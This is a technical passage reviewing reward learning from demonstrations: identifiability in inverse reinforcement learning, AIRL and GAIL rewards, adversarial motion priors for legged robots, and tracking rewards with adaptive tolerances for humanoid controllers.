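In the two-action example, GAIL's reward became flat once the learner matched the demonstrator. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, conclude from this that GAIL's discriminator is unsuitable as a reward. A second learner trained on the final reward would have no reason to prefer either action, and a reward frozen earlier in training would lead it to pick A every time. Only the policy seems to reflect the demonstrator's aims. Whether anyone can also extract a reward depends on how much behaviour reveals about rewards.

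### Two rewards for one behaviour

For example, a robot might be in a room S with two doors. The left door leads to a goal room G, where the robot stays forever, and the right door leads back into S. The demonstrator's true reward is 1 for each step in G and 0 for each step in S, with a discount factor of 0.9. The best policy is to take the left door. Being in G is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, and being in S is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9.

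Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that a designer can take any function $\Phi$ of the state, called a potential, and change the reward to

$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

without changing the optimal policy. Here $s'$ is the next state. This change is potential-based shaping. As with the pretraining reward of Xu and colleagues, the added terms cancel over an episode except at the start. Using the values above as the potential, with $\Phi(G)=10$ and $\Phi(S)=9$, gives these rewards:

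| Step | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Left door from S | 0 | 0 + 9 − 9 = 0 |
| Right door from S | 0 | 0 + 8.1 − 9 = −0.9 |
| A step in G | 1 | 1 + 9 − 10 = 0 |

Under both rewards, the left door is best, and trying the right door once lowers the return by 0.9. No number of demonstrations in these rooms can distinguish the two rewards. This reward ambiguity remains even if we ignore trivial solutions such as a reward of zero everywhere.

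Suppose the doors are now swapped, so that the right one leads to the goal. If the shaped reward depends on where the robot ends up, moving from S to G still earns 0 and staying in S still earns −0.9, so a new learner goes right. But GAIL's discriminator takes only the state and the action as input. A reward in that form still gives −0.9 for the right door and 0 for the left, because it was learned under the old layout. A new learner would keep taking the left door and never reach the goal. Fu and colleagues call a reward disentangled if it produces the same optimal policy as the true reward under every set of dynamics in question, where the dynamics are the rules for how actions change the state.

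### What demonstrations can reveal

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly how much is missing. They assume a maximum-entropy demonstrator, who takes every action with some probability and favours better ones, and they suppose that its policy $\pi_E$ is known perfectly. Then for any function $v$ of the state, the reward

$$r(s,a) = \lambda\log\pi_E(a\mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

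explains that policy, where $\lambda$ is the weight on entropy and $P$ gives the transition probabilities. Each choice of $v$ gives one such reward, and there are no others. Counting makes this plausible. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, a reward consists of $nk$ numbers. A policy supplies only $n(k-1)$, since the probabilities in each state add up to one, so $n$ numbers stay free.

A demonstrator who takes only the best actions reveals even less about the reward. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that any reward fits such a demonstrator as long as the same actions remain best. The penalty on the right door could then be 0.1 or 50.

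This often does no harm for training in the same environment, because every reward that fits leads to an optimal policy. Skalse and colleagues prove that this guarantee can fail when the dynamics change. If rewards may depend on the next state, we can choose any values for the state-action pairs whose outcomes have changed, and some reward with those values will still fit the original behaviour perfectly. For instance, nobody in the original rooms walks through the right door into G, so the demonstrations do not constrain the reward for doing so.

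Observing the demonstrator in several environments narrows the set of rewards that could explain its behavior. Cao and colleagues prove that observing it in two sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount factors, determines the reward up to an added constant. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows that if the observer can choose any environment, the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states.

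These guarantees may not hold when data are limited. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example with two states, in which the demonstrator wants to be in state 1. Actions have no effect in one environment and almost none in the other. The demonstrator therefore acts nearly at random in both, and the exact opposite of the true reward explains that behaviour almost perfectly. The two environments still pass the formal test for identifying the reward, however small the effect of actions in the second. In a third environment where actions matter, a policy trained on the recovered reward learns to avoid state 1.

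Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore replace the yes-or-no test with a measure of how different the environments are. They prove that a reward learned from demonstrations in two sufficiently different environments transfers to any dynamics, while one learned in a single environment can transfer if the dynamics change only slightly.

### Separating the reward from the dynamics

Fu and colleagues wanted a reusable reward from one environment. Their method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), keeps GAIL's training loop but gives the discriminator a fixed structure. The learner's own action probability enters as a known quantity, and the discriminator has to fit only a function $f$:

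$$D(s,a,s') = \frac{e^{f(s,a,s')}}{e^{f(s,a,s')}+\pi(a\mid s)}$$

The logit is then $f-\log\pi(a\mid s)$, and AIRL uses it as the reward. Over an episode, this reward sums to the total $f$ plus an entropy bonus.

With this structure, the learned reward $f$ does not become flat when the learner matches the demonstrator. $D$ is still one half everywhere, but that now requires $f$ to equal $\log\pi_E(a\mid s)$. In the earlier example, the demonstrator picks A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2. At a perfect match, the logit is 0 for both actions, while $f$ is −0.22 for A and −1.61 for B. A new learner trained on $f$ with the same entropy bonus would learn the same probabilities.

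However, $f$ is still a shaped reward (it is the log-probability that Xu and colleagues use for pretraining). It equals the advantage of each action in the training environment, like the last column of the door table, so it fails in the same way when the doors are swapped. Fu and colleagues therefore split it into two learned parts:

$$f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma\,h(s') - h(s)$$

Here $g$ is meant to be the reward and $h$ the potential. Since $g$ depends only on the current state, it has the same value for both doors. The preference for one door has to come from $h$, which can differ between the rooms behind them. In the example, $g(S)=0$, $g(G)=1$, $h(S)=9$ and $h(G)=10$ reproduce the whole shaped column. After training, the designer discards $h$ and keeps $g$, which is the true reward.

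Fu and colleagues prove that $g$ recovers the true reward up to a constant, provided that training reaches its optimum and three conditions hold:

- The true reward depends only on the state. This excludes, for example, a cost for the effort of a movement.
- The environment is deterministic.
- The dynamics are "decomposable". Two states count as linked if some third state can lead to either of them in one step, and chains of such links must connect all states.

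The restriction to states has a reason. They also prove that a reward which works under all dynamics can depend only on the state.

### The original transfer tests

In randomly generated worlds with 16 states and 4 actions, AIRL with a state-only $g$ recovered the true reward. After the dynamics changed, a new policy trained on that $g$ was optimal. When $g$ could also depend on the action, the new policy did only slightly better than random choice.

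In a second test, a point had to reach a goal in a small maze. The way round a wall was on the left during training and on the right in the test. Only AIRL with a state-only reward reached the goal consistently. The other rewards led the point along the old path, which was now blocked.

The third test used a simulated four-legged ant. Fu and colleagues learned a reward from demonstrations of running, then shrank and disabled two of the legs and trained a new policy. With AIRL's state-only reward, the ant turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs. It scored 130.3 on average over five runs, about 41 per cent of the 315.5 scored by a policy trained on the true reward, so the learned reward did transfer, but only partly. A policy that GAIL had trained on the intact ant scored −58.8.

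That last comparison does not test GAIL's reward, since Fu and colleagues reused GAIL's policy and never retrained a policy on its discriminator. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) nevertheless cites the ant as a demonstration that GAIL's reward contains the training dynamics. The ant result is not evidence for this claim, though the claim is sound in theory because the density ratio depends on how often each policy visits each state.

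The state-only restriction also lowered AIRL's score on an unmodified half-cheetah from 1,840 to 892. The demonstrator scored 1,811.

### Disputed conditions

Cao and colleagues point out that the decomposability condition leaves the role of actions unclear. If a world has only one action and every state can lead to every other, all its states are linked, but observing the agent reveals nothing about its reward because the agent has no choices.

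Assuming that some state-only reward explains the behaviour, they derive a necessary and sufficient condition. For any quantity that varies between states, there must be a state in which two actions lead to different expected values of that quantity. Otherwise the quantity could act as a hidden potential, changing the reward without changing any choice. In a deterministic environment, this condition reduces to the linking of states, so the original proof still holds there.

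In *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) defend AIRL with a different condition. They argue that the learned reward transfers if $\mathbf P - I$ has rank one below the number of states and the discount factor is close to 1. Here $\mathbf P$ is the matrix of probabilities that the demonstrator moves from one state to another, and $I$ is the identity matrix. In a follow-up, *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024) model the unknown $\mathbf P$ as random and prove that a large one almost always meets the rank condition. They conclude that AIRL's framework is not to blame for poor transfer.

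This defence does not work, because $\mathbf P$ averages over the demonstrator's actions and so discards information needed to identify the reward. The world with one action passes the rank test, although its reward cannot be identified. Conversely, a world can fail the test when its reward can be identified. Suppose a middle state has three actions, one that stays there and two that lead to separate states with no exit. The rank is then too low, but the demonstrator's choices determine a state-only reward under Cao and colleagues' condition.

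The experiments in these two papers are more useful. They show that a failed transfer can come from the reinforcement-learning algorithm rather than the form of the reward. Other researchers had reported poor transfer with AIRL when they ran it with soft actor-critic (SAC), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that reuses old experience and adds an entropy bonus. Zhang, Liu and colleagues instead used PPO to learn the reward and SAC only to train the new policy on it. In three maze transfers and two ant transfers, this combination performed nearly as well as training on the true reward, while learning the reward with SAC gave poor results. They attribute the poor results to SAC's entropy bonus in the first paper and to the variance from reusing old data in the second. The experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

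### Tests from 2026

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) test GAIL's reward more directly in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They generated small worlds with 20 states and 5 actions, gave each method 100 demonstrations, and measured the worst loss over 1,000 unseen sets of dynamics. The methods that learn a reward trained a new policy for each set of dynamics, while the others reused one policy. Each method could learn from ten training environments, which differed from one another either to a similar degree or unevenly. The table gives the loss multiplied by 100, and lower is better.

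| Method | Training environments used | What it reuses | Even differences | Uneven differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | One | Reward | 26.6 | 96.1 |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | One | Reward | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| Behaviour cloning | One | Policy | 15.1 | 20.0 |
| RIME, a robust imitation method | Several | Policy | 4.9 | 24.5 |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | All ten in rotation | Reward | 3.2 | 19.6 |
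| Inverse reinforcement learning | Chosen for information | Reward | 2.9 | 12.6 |

With demonstrations from one environment, reusing a reward was worse than reusing a cloned policy, and GAIL's reward was the worst. Varied demonstrations helped most when the environments differed evenly. RIME achieved much of that gain without a reward, but when the environments differed unevenly, reusing the best learned reward gave about half RIME's loss.

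The most informative environment can be one where the demonstrator cannot succeed. In a separate maze experiment, the selection rule often picked mazes with unreachable goals. The demonstrator wandered at random in these mazes, which showed that it valued all the reachable squares equally.

These worlds are tiny, and Villin and colleagues did not test AIRL. *ConTraIRL* (Gui, Doshi and Banerjee, 2026) still describes reward transfer on larger continuous-control tasks as unreliable for new combinations of dynamics and goals. Its method, which learns separate representations of dynamics and goals, transferred better than earlier methods but used some supervision from the target task.

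### Three claims about a learned reward

Saying that a method "learned the reward" can mean three things, each of which needs different evidence: that the reward trains the learner it was trained with, that it would train a new learner from scratch, or that it represents what the demonstrator wanted.

A good final policy is evidence only that the learned reward worked for this learner. The reward had to guide the learner usefully at each stage of training, but it may be useless afterwards, as GAIL's is once the policy matches the expert perfectly.

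Showing that a learned reward can train a new learner requires freezing the reward, training a new policy from random initialization, and measuring the result. Researchers have frozen learned rewards in this way for RILe, a method in which a trainer supplies the reward, and for language models. A report of such a test should also state whether the dynamics changed. If the dynamics are unchanged, a shaped reward is sufficient in principle, but a new learner may visit states that neither the demonstrator nor the old learner visited, where the frozen reward is an extrapolation.

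Successfully training a new learner on a learned reward does not show that the reward captures what the demonstrator wanted. In the two rooms, the shaped reward trains a new learner perfectly, yet it makes a step in the goal room worth no more than a step through the left door. Recovering the demonstrator's aims also requires a correct model of how the demonstrator chooses, and Skalse and colleagues note that people are rarely perfectly optimal or random in the way these models assume. The true reward is also not always the best one to train on. In the two rooms, it gives a new learner no reward until the learner happens to reach the goal, while the shaped reward penalises the wrong door at the first attempt.

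## Adversarial rewards for robot locomotion

An engineer who wants a robot to walk usually needs the reward to train just one policy, so it matters little that an adversarial reward becomes constant when the learner matches the demonstrator. The reward must still guide this learner to good movement, and it should do so better than a fixed reward to justify the added complexity.

Tracking rewards such as DeepMimic's compare the robot with one frame of a recording at a time, so the engineer needs a rule for choosing the frame. For a single clip, a clock is enough. But a robot that follows a joystick needs a different piece of recording from one moment to the next, and earlier systems relied on a separate motion planner to select it. In walking, the task keeps changing while the manner of moving should stay the same, so *AMP* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2021) uses a separate reward for each. Peng,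 Ma and colleagues developed the method, Adversarial Motion Priors, for computer animation, and roboticists have since adopted it widely.

### How Adversarial Motion Priors work

At each step the learner receives

$$r_t = w^G r^G_t + w^S r^S_t$$

The task reward $r^G$ is a simple formula written by an engineer, such as one that rewards moving in a given direction at a given speed. The style reward $r^S$ comes from a discriminator that compares the learner's movements with a set of motion clips. Peng and colleagues gave each reward a weight of 0.5 in every task.

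The discriminator's input is a transition, or two consecutive states a thirtieth of a second apart. It contains no actions because motion capture does not record them. Each state consists of the pelvis's velocity and rate of rotation, the angle and speed of each joint, and the positions of the hands and feet relative to the body. The input also excludes the goal, so the same clips can be used for any task.

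GAIL trains its discriminator as a classifier. AMP instead fits a score $d$ by least squares, with a target of 1 for demonstrations and −1 for the learner, and adds a penalty on the slope of the score:

$$\min_d\;\mathbb{E}_E\big[(d-1)^2\big]+\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[(d+1)^2\big]+\frac{w^{\mathrm{gp}}}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_E\big[\lVert\nabla d\rVert^2\big]$$

The score then becomes a reward between 0 and 1:

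$$r^S=\max\big[0,\;1-\tfrac14(d-1)^2\big]$$

Leaving the penalty aside, the best score for a transition is

$$d^*=\frac{\rho_E-\rho_\pi}{\rho_E+\rho_\pi}=2D^*-1$$

where $\rho_E$ and $\rho_\pi$ now measure how often the demonstrations and the learner produce that transition. An optimal score therefore carries the same information as the probability $D$, and the style reward equals $1-(1-D)^2$. It is 0 for movements that only the learner makes and 0.75 at a perfect match, and it approaches 1 for movements that the learner makes far too rarely. Like GAIL's reward, it is never negative, so it has the same bias towards survival, which helps with walking.

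Peng and colleagues chose a least-squares loss because the usual classification loss flattens out once the discriminator is confident, which gives the learner little signal for improvement. Least squares had already made training more stable in image generation. It can still saturate, because an optimal discriminator assigns −1 to every movement absent from the demonstrations.

The slope penalty, usually called a gradient penalty, flattens the discriminator's score around the demonstrations, with a coefficient of 10. Without it, an imperfect discriminator may give scores that keep rising beyond the demonstrations, which rewards the learner for overshooting them. Further training corrects the discriminator, the learner turns back, and the two can oscillate. Peng and colleagues found the penalty to be the most important of the components they tested. When they removed it, performance fluctuated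 widely during training and the final motions had visible flaws.

The rest of the loop resembles GAIL's, with PPO as the reinforcement-learning algorithm. The discriminator also trains on transitions from earlier rounds, which stops it from overfitting to the latest batch. As in DeepMimic, episodes start at random points in the clips and, for most tasks, end if the character falls. Training each policy took 100 to 300 million samples, or 30 to 140 hours on 16 processor cores.

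Even an ideal learner may be unable to match the data perfectly, because the clips record a human actor whose body differs from the simulated one, and some transitions may be physically impossible for the learner. If so, the value of the imitation game described in the earlier sections is above zero, and a strong enough discriminator could always distinguish the learner's transitions from the actor's. Peng and colleagues nevertheless found that the reward worked for a wide range of motions.

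### What the style reward permits

Suppose the task reward also runs from 0 to 1, the two rewards have equal weights, and the discriminator is optimal. A learner that moves exactly like the clips then loses 0.75 of style reward per step if it switches to movements absent from the clips. Switching increases its total reward only if its task reward rises by more than that. Smaller departures from the clips reduce the style reward less, so the learner can adapt its movements to the task.

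The clips therefore limit which tasks the learner can do well. In one experiment, a simulated humanoid had to move in a given direction at speeds from 1 to 5 metres per second. With 56 clips of walking, jogging and running, lasting about seven minutes, it earned 90 per cent of the maximum task return. It walked at low speeds, jogged at about 2.5 metres per second and ran at about 4.5, without being told when to switch. With walking clips alone, it never ran, and its return fell to 46 per cent. With running clips alone, its return was 63 per cent because it could not move slowly enough.

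The learner can also combine motions from separate clips. To train a humanoid to hit a distant target, Peng and colleagues supplied clips of walking and clips of punching, but none of someone walking up to a target and punching it. The humanoid learned that sequence and earned 73 per cent of the maximum return. The discriminator scores each short transition separately, so any sequence whose transitions look plausible can score well, whereas a tracking reward would need someone to write the whole sequence first.

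Scoring short transitions also lets the learner take shortcuts. Given a single clip of a front flip, the learner sometimes shuffled forwards without ever flipping. The positive reward for every step spent upright probably contributes, since an attempted flip risks ending the episode. When Peng and colleagues removed the joint velocities from the discriminator's input and asked for a roll, the learner lay on the ground in a fixed pose.

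A larger problem is mode collapse, in which the learner imitates only a small part of a varied dataset. Peng and colleagues report that AMP is prone to this, although the objective itself does not favour it. Suppose half the clips show walking and half show dancing, and the learner only walks. An optimal $D$ is then 1/3 for walking, which gives a style reward of 0.56, and 1 for dancing, which would give the full reward of 1. But the learner can earn the higher reward only by producing transitions that look like the dancing clips, and its first clumsy attempts will not resemble them.

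### From animation to real robots

Hand-written rewards for real legged robots tend to be long. According to *Partial Motion Imitation for Learning Cart Pushing with Legged Manipulators* (Das, Byrd and colleagues, 2026), a reward for stable walking alone can have 10 to 20 terms or more, such as energy use, foot contact and jerky movement. Each term needs a weight, and changing one weight can require retuning the others.

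In 2022, Escontrela, Peng and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions* that a style reward learned from a motion dataset could replace much of this work, and they applied the method to a quadruped robot. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *ADP*, describe the resulting gait as natural and energy-efficient. Peng and colleagues had noted for AMP that natural movements already tend to be economical, so a learner that copies them could plausibly save energy even without an explicit energy term.

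*Learning Agile Skills via Adversarial Imitation of Rough Partial Demonstrations* (Li, Vlastelica and colleagues, 2023) introduced WASABI. According to Das and colleagues, the method learned agile behaviour from approximate demonstrations that covered only part of the robot's state. An adversarial reward suits such data because it depends only on whether the learner's movements resemble the demonstrations overall, whereas a tracking reward would pull the learner towards every faulty frame.

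Also in 2023, Wu and colleagues replaced animal recordings with motions that an optimisation program computed from a simplified model of the robot. Their quadruped learned to cross varied terrain. Using software to generate demonstrations for adversarial imitation gave researchers new choices about what to demonstrate.

### Choosing what the discriminator compares

A learner has to imitate only what the discriminator can measure. Two projects from 2026 changed the discriminator's input and left the rest of AMP largely unchanged.

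Lee and colleagues wanted a humanoid that recovers from pushes. AMP's discriminator compares joint angles, speeds and limb positions, but a push changes the body's momentum and the forces under the feet before the joints react. In their tests, a measure of deviation based on momentum and forces reached half its peak 20 milliseconds after a sideways push, while one based on the joints took 160 milliseconds.

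Their method, Adversarial Dynamics Priors (ADP), therefore leaves the joints out. For each step, its discriminator receives:

- the velocity of the robot's centre of mass
- its angular momentum, and how fast part of that momentum is changing
- the force on each foot, and whether the foot is on the ground
- the commanded velocity, and how far the robot is from it

The input covers eight consecutive time steps, because a single one does not show the timing of footfalls. The demonstrations come from an optimisation program that treats the robot as one rigid body with two feet. It generates running, walking, turning, sidestepping and backward walking motions, but no joint angles. The loss and the reward formula are almost the same as AMP's.

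Lee and colleagues compared four policies in simulation for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints. A sudden push from the front, the back or either side changed each robot's velocity by 3 metres per second. The table gives averages over the four directions.

| Method | Stayed upright | Recovery time | Velocity error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reinforcement learning | 5.5% | 10.52 s | 2.89 m/s |
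| Fixed reward on ADP's features | 14.1% | 9.73 s | 2.68 m/s |
| AMP | 73.4% | 4.76 s | 1.30 m/s |
| ADP | 91.4% | 2.48 s | 0.84 m/s |

ADP's advantage over plain reinforcement learning is very large, but its advantage over AMP is less secure. The last two columns partly repeat the first, because every fall adds a fixed penalty to both. ADP's discriminator also receives the command and the robot's error in following it, so its reward includes information about the task that AMP's does not. The result also depends heavily on the length of the window. ADP kept the robot upright in only 49.2 per cent of trials with 4 steps and 33.6 per cent with 16, both well below AMP. Lee and colleagues chose 8 steps because it did best in these same push tests.

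Lee and colleagues also report the largest push that each method survives more than 80 per cent of the time. They give 99 newton-seconds for AMP, which does not match the table, where AMP stays upright in only 73.4 per cent of trials at that push size. ADP's threshold is 115.5 newton-seconds, the next larger push they tested. The AMP baseline learned from computed motions, and they acknowledge that good motion capture might have made it stronger. They showed the real robot's recoveries on video but did not measure them.

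The fixed reward in the second row used the same features and demonstrations as ADP, but it was a weak baseline for measuring the value of a discriminator. It rewarded the learner for staying near the average of each type of motion, and the average of a walking cycle does not match any moment in the cycle.

Das and colleagues narrowed the discriminator's input in a different way. Their robot, a four-legged Unitree Go2 with an arm on its back, had to push a child's shopping cart. They first trained a walking policy on rough ground, then used it as the demonstrator for the cart-pushing policy. The discriminator received only the rotation of the body and the positions and speeds of the leg joints, which left the arm free to move as the task required. They trained every policy in one simulator and tested it in a second with somewhat different physics.

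| Method | Survival in training simulator | Survival in second simulator |
|---|---|---|
| No imitation | 96.8% | 63.6% |
| Style reward on the whole body | 97.2% | 31.6% |
| Style reward on the legs only | 99.9% | 94.4% |
| Fixed walking policy with a learned arm | 97.5% | 66.0% |

In the training simulator, the style reward helped little, and the policy without imitation followed speed and heading commands slightly more accurately. However, its bounding gait worked poorly under the new physics, while imitating the legs produced a steady trot. Imitating the whole body was worse than not imitating at all, because the demonstrator had never held a cart and kept its arm close to its body. The learner copied this arm position, so the gripper slipped off the handle.

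Training with this style reward still required reward engineering. The demonstrator learned to walk from a long hand-written reward, and the cart-pushing reward has more than a dozen terms. The style reward helped carry a robust gait over to a new task, though so far only in simulation.

### Direct comparisons with tracking rewards

None of these robot experiments compares an adversarial reward with a good tracking reward. *Feature-Based vs. GAN-Based Learning from Demonstrations* (2025), a survey of the two families, observes that practitioners often choose between them by precedent or anecdotal success. (Its "feature-based" methods include tracking rewards, and its "GAN-based" methods are the adversarial ones.)

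The AMP paper makes one direct comparison with the DeepMimic tracking method, for which Peng and colleagues trained AMP on one clip at a time without a task reward. They measured the average distance between each joint and its position in the clip, after aligning the two motions in time so that AMP would not be penalized for moving faster or slower than the clip. The table shows some of the results in centimetres.

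| Motion | Tracking reward | AMP |
|---|---|---|
| Walk | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| Run | 2.8 | 7.5 |
| Cartwheel | 3.9 | 6.7 |
| Backflip | 7.6 | 15.0 |
| Spin | 6.3 | 4.7 |
| Side flip | 19.1 | 12.4 |

Tracking had the lower error on every motion except the spin and the side flip, or 18 of the 20, including those of a simulated dog and a Tyrannosaurus. It also generally learned faster. Peng and colleagues call the quality comparable. That is fair for walking, where the difference is about a centimetre, but less so for the backflip.

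A newer comparison comes from a benchmark. Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2026), in *LocoMuJoCo*, provide a common set of simulated bodies, motion clips, learning algorithms and error measures, so that researchers can compare imitation methods without rebuilding everything themselves. The version of November 2026 includes nine humanoid robots, three models of the human body and four quadrupeds. (Researchers have also used the benchmark to test RILe, the trainer-based method.)

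In one experiment, Al-Hafez and colleagues trained a simulated Unitree H1 humanoid on 12 motion clips, with five runs per clip and method. Both methods used PPO with the same settings and differed only in the reward, which was either a DeepMimic-style tracking reward or GAIL's discriminator reward. GAIL's median error in joint positions was about 1.8 times that of the tracking reward, and its errors in the positions and orientations of body parts were 1.8 to 2.2 times as large. The gap remained after the movements were aligned in time, so timing alone does not explain it.

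Al-Hafez and colleagues suggest that a discriminator is hard to train on whole-body motion without a more explicit signal at each step. Their experiment does not test this explanation, and GAIL might have done better with settings chosen for it. They also describe AMP and recommend it for tasks that need a particular style, but report no results for it. The benchmark therefore shows that tracking beats plain GAIL at copying a clip, but not how tracking compares with AMP, which uses a gradient penalty, a least-squares loss and an added task reward.

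Both comparisons measure distance from a particular clip, which is very close to what a tracking reward optimises. They don't show which reward is better when the robot has to do something no clip shows.

### What the leading humanoid trackers use

Three of the most capable humanoid controllers of 2026 all use tracking rewards with fixed formulas. Liao, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *BeyondMimic*, set the pattern, and *Science Robotics* published their work in 2026. Their reward adds four terms, for the positions, orientations, velocities and rotation rates of selected body parts. Each has the same exponential form as DeepMimic's terms:

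$$\exp\big(-\bar e/\sigma^2\big)$$

where $\bar e$ is the mean squared error over those body parts and $\sigma$ is a tolerance. For positions, $\sigma$ is 0.3 metres. If every body part is 10 centimetres off, the term is 0.89, and at 60 centimetres it is 0.02. Three small penalties discourage jerky actions, joints near their limits and collisions between body parts. The tolerances stay constant, although some other trackers tighten them as the learner improves.

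The reward also partly addresses an old objection to tracking, which is that a strict tracking reward makes a robot that has been pushed aside hurry back to its position in the recording. BeyondMimic moves the reference motion along the ground to the robot's current position and turns it to the robot's heading before measuring most of the errors. The robot can then drift without losing reward for its posture.

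BeyondMimic adapts training to the learner through a curriculum, not a co-adapted reward. It divides each recording into one-second pieces and starts more episodes in the pieces where the learner often fails. With uniform practice, the learner could not complete three recordings, each several minutes long, even after 30,000 rounds of training, but with the curriculum it completed them after 8,000 to 10,000. The resulting policies, all trained with the same settings, performed two cartwheels in a row, sprints, and jumps with a full turn on a real G1.

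*SONIC* (Luo, Yuan et al., 2025) scaled this approach up, training one policy on 611 hours of motion with 128 GPUs for seven days. Its reward again scores errors in pose and velocity and subtracts penalties for unstable movement. In simulation, the largest model followed 99.6 per cent of clips showing kinds of motion absent from its training data. On a real G1, the controller completed 123 of 124 test motions.

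Luo and colleagues prefer tracking because each frame supplies an explicit target, so the signal stays informative however varied the dataset becomes. A discriminator has to separate real from generated movement across the whole dataset at once. They argue that this gets harder as the dataset grows, making the feedback less informative and leading to mode collapse. This fits what Peng and colleagues reported for AMP. However, Luo and colleagues compare SONIC only with three other trackers and a walking controller that has a hand-designed reward. They do not compare it with an adversarial method trained on the same 611 hours, so their argument rests on earlier, smaller studies.

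*SuperMimic* (Liao, Shao and colleagues, 2026) kept BeyondMimic's reward almost unchanged and replaced the learning algorithm. It learns a neural-network model of the simulator and improves the policy by differentiating the return through that model. After three hours of training on one graphics processor, the policy failed on 25 of 129,514 motions, compared with 179 for SONIC's published policy. SuperMimic had trained on these motions, and SONIC on the larger collection they come from.

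In a more controlled test on a smaller dataset, Liao and colleagues trained SuperMimic and PPO with the same reward and motions. SuperMimic reached 82 per cent of the maximum return in 1.2 hours. PPO reached 60 per cent after 18 hours on one processor, and 72 per cent on eight. Since the reward was identical, the whole gain came from better optimisation. A poor result with a tracking reward may therefore be due to the learning algorithm, as AIRL's failed transfers sometimes were.

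Learners can exploit a fixed reward too, as one of the changes in SuperMimic shows. PPO adds random noise to its actions, which makes the limbs shake and lowers the reward for matching velocities. When the recording brings two body parts close together, a learner can press them against each other to damp the shaking and raise its reward. BeyondMimic's collision penalty guards against this form of reward hacking. SuperMimic's policy trains without that noise in its imagined practice, so Liao and colleagues could drop the penalty.

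### Where each kind of reward works better

The evidence favours tracking for reproducing recorded motion accurately. Tracking won most of the direct comparisons and produced the most impressive results on real humanoids. It needs motion data for the robot's whole body and a reference for every moment of operation.

That second requirement was the original reason for using AMP, and it has become easier to meet. SONIC includes a motion planner, trained on the same recordings, which turns a command such as a speed and a direction into a short reference motion in under five milliseconds on a laptop. With this planner, the controller stayed upright in 98.5 per cent of simulated runs at commanded speeds of up to 5 metres per second, compared with 43 per cent for OpenHomie, the walking controller with the hand-designed reward. An engineer who has hundreds of hours of recorded motion and can train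 a planner therefore no longer needs an adversarial reward just because the tasks change. None of these studies compared such a system with AMP on the same tasks.

The case for an adversarial reward is stronger when no suitable reference motion exists. ADP's demonstrations contain no joint angles, so a whole-body tracker could not follow them directly. In cart pushing, the legs should move as they did before, but their timing depends on the cart, and no recording shows what the arm should do. AMP needed only a few minutes of clips to learn to walk, jog and run on command, and WASABI could work with rough demonstrations. In each case, the learner has to follow its data in some respects and depart from it in others.

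A trained tracker can also learn a new task without a planner. In a preliminary study, Liao and colleagues added a small network to SuperMimic that turns velocity commands into inputs for the tracker, and trained it on a task reward alone. This training left the part of the tracker that produces the movements unchanged, so the robot's style came from that part rather than a style reward. In 650 of 672 tests, the network settled closer to the commanded velocity than one trained on the tracking reward. Peng and colleagues had tried a similar arrangement as an alternative to AMP in 2021. It learned tasks faster, but the upper network could send the lower one inputs it had never received in training, which made the movements unnatural. AMP's discriminator lowers the reward when movements become unnatural. The SuperMimic study measured how well the robot followed commands and whether it fell,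 but not how natural its movements looked.

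## Rewards that tighten as the learner improves

BeyondMimic keeps the tolerances in its tracking reward constant throughout training. Other methods keep the reward formula but adjust a tolerance or similar parameter as the learner's measured error changes, which makes the reward co-adapted. Unlike adversarial imitation, these methods don't need a second network trained against the learner.

### Why a tolerance should move

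A simple tracking reward is $r=\exp(-e/s)$, where $e$ is the error and $s$ is the tolerance. The slope of this reward has size

$$\left|\frac{dr}{de}\right|=\frac{1}{s}\exp(-e/s)$$

The reward's slope determines how much more reward a slightly better attempt receives than a slightly worse one, although PPO doesn't use the slope directly. If that difference is small, random variation can hide it, and other parts of the reward, such as penalties for effort, can outweigh it.

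Differentiating the slope with respect to the tolerance gives

$$\frac{d}{ds}\Big[\frac{1}{s}\exp(-e/s)\Big]=\frac{e-s}{s^3}\exp(-e/s)$$

This is positive while $s$ is below $e$ and negative above it, so the slope is largest when the tolerance equals the current error.

| Error | Slope with tolerance 0.3 | Slope with tolerance 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.23 | 0.05 |
| 0.05 | 2.82 | 7.36 |

A beginner with an error of 0.3 gets almost no signal from the tight tolerance. Once its error falls to 0.05, the loose tolerance gives it less than half the signal of the tight one. The same rule holds for rewards of the form $\exp(-e^2/\sigma^2)$, which are steepest at a given error $e$ when $\sigma=e$.

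### KungfuBot's adaptive tolerance

In *KungfuBot*, Xie, Han and colleagues (2025) trained a Unitree G1 humanoid to reproduce kicks, spins and dances, with a separate policy for each motion. Nine terms of their reward have the form $\exp(-x/s)$, where $x$ is usually a mean squared error. Each has its own tolerance $s$, which they call a tracking factor.

They describe the choice of tolerance as a bilevel problem, in which one optimisation contains another. The inner problem is ordinary training with a given tolerance:

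$$\max_{x}\;\sum_{i=1}^{N}\exp(-x_i/s)+R(x)$$

Here $x_i$ is the expected error at step $i$ of the motion, and $R$ is everything else that affects training, including the physics and the other rewards. The outer problem is to find the tolerance that leaves the smallest total error after training. Engineers normally do this by hand, training a policy, checking the result and trying another value. Xie and colleagues derive that the best tolerance equals the average error of the trained policy.

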